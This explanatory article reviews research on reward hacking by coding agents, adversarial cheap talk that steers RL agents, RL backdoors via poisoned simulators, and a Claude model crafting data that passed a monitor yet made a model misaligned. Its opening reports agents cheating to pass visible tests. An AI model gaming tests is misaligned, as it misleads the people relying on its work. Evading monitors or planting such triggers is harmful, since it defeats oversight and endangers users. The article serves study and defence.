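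Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment, the record started empty, and 33% of agents still cheated in the first round. A follow-up traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, but mainly within the same conversation. Within it, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared.

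## Influencing a learner through irrelevant messages

In the accumulation experiments, a predecessor's behaviour gave the learner information it lacked. The messages in the cheap talk study contain no new information, so they can affect the Victim only through the way it learns.

### The Cheap Talk MDP

Researchers usually describe an RL task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards R(s, a), a discount factor γ and the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A *Cheap Talk MDP* adds a set of possible messages and a function f that assigns one message to each state. The Victim sees both s and f(s) when it chooses an action. Neither P nor R depends on the message. The Adversary chooses f to maximise an objective J, which could be almost anything, including the Victim's failure.

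In Cartpole, for example, the Victim pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The state consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The message is some extra numbers added to the end of that list.

Lu and colleagues designed this setting because earlier attacks on RL often assumed much more access to the victim. Their Adversary cannot

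- hide or distort any part of the state,
- change the rewards or the workings of the environment,
- add randomness, since a given state always produces the same message,
- change its rule f while a Victim is training, or
- see the Victim's actions or weights.

Two propositions in the paper show how little influence this leaves the Adversary. Proposition 1 is about a Victim that uses a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message. Because f never changes, the Victim always sees state s with the message f(s), so it uses only one entry per state. If the table starts with the same values for all messages, the Victim learns exactly as it would have with any other messages. Without this condition, the Adversary could choose where the Victim's learning begins. For example, if the entry for state s with message 0 started at 0 and the entry for s with message 1 started at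 5, the Adversary could choose either starting value through its message.

Proposition 2 applies to any Victim whose algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Each state comes with exactly one message, so a Cheap Talk MDP only relabels the states of the original task, and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee doesn't cover speed, so the Victim may take longer to reach an optimal policy.

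Neural networks trained with PPO meet neither condition. Lu and colleagues conclude that any effect the Adversary has on such a Victim must come from a failure in its function approximation or learning algorithm.

### How a message can interfere with learning

Suppose a learner estimates the value of a state as v = w·x, with all its weights w starting at zero. There are two states, with inputs A = (1, 0, 1) and B = (0, 1, m). The first two numbers identify the state and the last is the message. The correct values are 1 for A and −1 for B.

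The learner first visits A. Its estimate is 0, so its error is 1, and a step of size 0.5 changes the weights by 0.5 × 1 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0, 0.5). The estimate for A is now correct, at 1. The step also moves the estimate for B from 0 to 0.5m, even though the learner has never visited B. A table would have left B's estimate at 0. If m = −1, B's estimate is now −0.5, halfway to its target, and if m = 1, it is 0.5, further from the target than before.

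If the learner keeps alternating between A and B, it eventually gets both values right whichever message it receives, much as in Proposition 2. With m = −1, B's error is 0.5 after the first update for A and 0.125 after the second. With the harmful message, m = 1, the error is three times as large at each stage, at 1.5 and then 0.375.

Researchers call this effect *gradient interference*. The gradient of a state's error gives the direction in which an update for that state changes the weights. If the product of the gradients for two states is positive, learning about one also helps with the other, and if it is negative, the updates work against each other. With the usual squared error (½ × error²), the product for A and B at the start is −m, which is 1 for the helpful message and −1 for the harmful one.

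### Training the Adversary

Working out good messages by hand is only possible for a learner this small. Lu and colleagues instead use Adversarial Cheap Talk (ACT), an algorithm with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a new Victim with random weights trains from start to finish with ordinary PPO. At every step, the Adversary, a neural network with weights φ, computes the message. After training ends, ACT averages the Victim's reward over the whole run. If the aim is to help, this average is the Adversary's score, and Lu and colleagues call the Adversary an *Ally*. If the aim is to harm, the score is the negative of this average.

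The outer loop improves φ with *evolution strategies* (ES). ES makes many copies of a set of weights, adds different random noise to each copy and scores them all. It then shifts the original weights by an average of the noise, in which the noise from higher-scoring copies counts more.

In the version described by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the update is

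φ ← φ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise for copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, n is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the noise and α is the step size. Suppose φ is a single number, σ is 0.1, and two copies with noise +1 and −1 score 30 and 20. The sum is then 10, and dividing it by 2 × 0.1 gives 50. This is the slope of the score between the two copies, which are 0.2 apart, so ES has estimated a gradient without differentiating anything.

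That matters here because a message may affect the Victim's reward only many thousands of steps later, after many weight updates. Salimans and colleagues point out that the noise in an ordinary policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps, while the corresponding term for ES, which uses only the final score, does not depend on that number.

ACT requires a very large number of training runs. For Cartpole, it trained about 8.4 million Victims in two hours on four GPUs, or nearly 1,200 complete training runs per second. This is feasible because Cartpole is simple and its Victims are small.

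ES has since become much faster. Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 parallel workers. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues used populations of more than a million and made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Alistair Letcher and Jakob Foerster worked on both this study and the cheap talk paper. The new method saves time by running many slightly different copies of one network together. In ACT, however, most of the computation goes into training the Victims, whose weights diverge as they learn, so an attack on a large model would probably still take a lot of computation.

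### Effects on training

Lu and colleagues tested ACT on Cartpole and three other tasks. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, and in Reacher, it moves a robot arm to a target. The last task was Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. For comparison, they also trained Victims with random messages and with messages that were always zero, since extra inputs might affect learning regardless of what they contain.

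Victims did worse than these baselines with the harmful Adversary and better with the Ally. On Cartpole, Lu and colleagues describe a Victim that had learned to balance the pole but often ran into the edge of the track before the maximum of 200 steps. With the Adversary, the Pendulum Victim learned to spin the pendulum instead of holding it upright, and the Reacher Victim spun its arm instead of moving it to the target. With the Ally, Victims balanced the pole for all 200 steps, held the pendulum upright and reached the target.

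Spinning is a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different strategy would be better. An RL agent collects its own training data, so early interference can have lasting effects. If the Victim rarely gets the pendulum upright at first, it collects few examples of the behaviour it needs to learn. The analysis of gradient interference also supports the explanation that the Adversary harms the Victim through the parameters the Victim shares across states.

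An Ally can help a Victim that already sees the full state because the Victim still has to learn how to act on it. In Cartpole, the best push depends on a combination of all four numbers in the state, which the network has to discover by trial and error. If a message were positive when the cart should go right and negative when it should go left, the network would only have to learn to follow that one input. In the trained Victims, actions and messages did seem closely related, with the Adversary as well as with the Ally. An Ally can also do well by making the Victim learn sooner, because the score is an average over the whole of training.

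Lu and colleagues also compared ACT with Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), a 2017 method in which the adversary trains by RL alongside the agent it is trying to defeat. The original RARL adversary applied forces to simulated robots, but in this comparison it could only send messages, and the Victim learned to ignore them. This is probably because a RARL adversary learns to harm the Victim as it currently is, and a Victim that keeps learning can correct for that. ACT scores the Adversary on the whole of a Victim's training, including any attempt to correct for the Adversary's messages.

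### Steering a trained Victim

In a second set of experiments, Lu and colleagues tried to control the Victim after it had finished learning. They used one Adversary, with weights φ, to write the messages during training, and another, with weights ψ, to write to the same channel once the Victim's weights were frozen. ES adjusts φ and ψ together, scoring them jointly by how well the trained Victim serves the Adversary's goal.

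The first Adversary therefore has to teach the Victim to respond to messages in a way that the second can exploit. The small learner from the earlier example shows how this is possible. The message always accompanied A during training, so the update for A gave both the same weight. The weights are now (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the estimate for A is 1. Changing A's message from 1 to −1 lowers the estimate to 0, and changing it to −3 lowers the estimate to −1, even though nothing else about A has changed.

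A Victim that used a table would not have this weakness, because the table would have a separate entry for A with the new message, and training would never have changed that entry. A new message could make this Victim behave as if it were untrained, but could not control which actions it took.

Lu and colleagues steered Victims on three of the tasks. On Cartpole, the Victim moved the cart to a place the Adversary had chosen. On Pendulum, it held the pendulum near a chosen angle instead of upright, and on Reacher it moved the arm to a different target. The Victims' behavior changed immediately, without further training. While the first Adversary's messages were still in place, the Victims generally performed their intended tasks well, so a developer who tested them then would have had little reason for suspicion.

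The researchers compared this steering with several alternatives, including an oracle with access that the Adversary lacked. The Adversary's control was close to optimal, and the results varied little across 10 Victims. The second Adversary gets only one attempt at each Victim and cannot see its weights or practise on it, so to get such consistent results it must be using something that PPO produces reliably from different random starting points.

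### Objections and defences

Developers often use neural networks because they don't know which inputs matter, and they rely on training to determine this. A learner can therefore receive irrelevant inputs that its developer could have removed if they had known. For example, a robot's camera might have a screen in view that someone else controls. If the picture on the screen depended on where the robot was, and the screen covered nothing important, it would be a cheap talk channel.

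Lu and colleagues restrict the attacker to one fixed rule, which they consider necessary for the results to be informative. If the messages changed during training or were partly random, they could make the task itself harder to learn, and it would be unclear whether the Victim's algorithm caused any failure. The restriction doesn't exaggerate the threat, even if a real attacker would not keep to one rule, because an attacker who is free to change the rule can also leave it unchanged, and so can do at least as much.

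The simplest defence is to remove or overwrite any input the task does not require. This in effect protected the baseline Victims, whose messages were always zero. Overwriting the channel only after training would stop the second Adversary, but the Victim could perform badly if it had come to rely on the messages. A developer could also test a trained agent by changing one input at a time and checking whether its behaviour changes when it shouldn't. All of these measures require knowing which inputs are irrelevant, which is easy for four numbers describing a cart and much harder for a camera image.

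Lu and colleagues tested the attack only on four small simulated tasks, where millions of practice runs are feasible. The attacker never needs to see the real Victim's weights, but it needs a simulator of the task and has to know roughly how the Victim will learn. If the Victim's training takes weeks, practising on millions of complete training runs would be impractical. The attack would have to work from far fewer runs or carry over from smaller Victims, and the experiments don't establish that either is possible.

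### Later attacks on training

Most research on steering an agent after training concerns *backdoor attacks*, in which the attacker tampers with training so that the agent later takes a particular action whenever it sees a certain signal, called the *trigger*. Backdoor attacks differ from cheap talk mainly in how much access the attacker has.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumed an attacker who had broken into the agent's training computer and could change its observations and rewards. The attack succeeded while changing less than 0.05% of the training data, but the false rewards could fall far outside the normal range, which made them easy to detect. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) kept the rewards within that range but also let the attacker alter the record of the agent's actions. The paper mentions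 adversarial cheap talk as a different form of training-time attack.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) removed the attacker's access to rewards. The attacker publishes a simulator that others use to train their agents. They can change what the agent sees and what its actions lead to, but can neither see nor change the rewards, which the victim computes separately. On three simulated robot tasks, the agents took the attacker's chosen action more than 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and otherwise performed about as well as normal agents. The attack also worked on real robots, causing one to crash at an intersection.

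In the three simulated robot tasks, the trigger was an extra number at the end of the agent's observation, much like a cheap talk message. However, the simulator also made the agent's actions go wrong if the agent ignored the trigger, which gave it a good reason to obey. A cheap talk Adversary cannot change the consequences of the agent's actions. It also has to know the task in advance so that it can practise, whereas the same malicious simulator can work on tasks its author has never seen.

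Rathbun and colleagues found no existing defence that applied directly to their attack. Some defences compare an agent's behaviour with clean training data, which a developer whose only simulator is compromised does not have. For now, the researchers recommend using simulators whose code the developer can inspect, although inspection may miss a well-hidden attack.

Practising an attack in advance has also worked with language models. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) let a Claude model practise against a monitor that screens training data. The Claude model eventually wrote data that passed the screening but still made a small research model misaligned.
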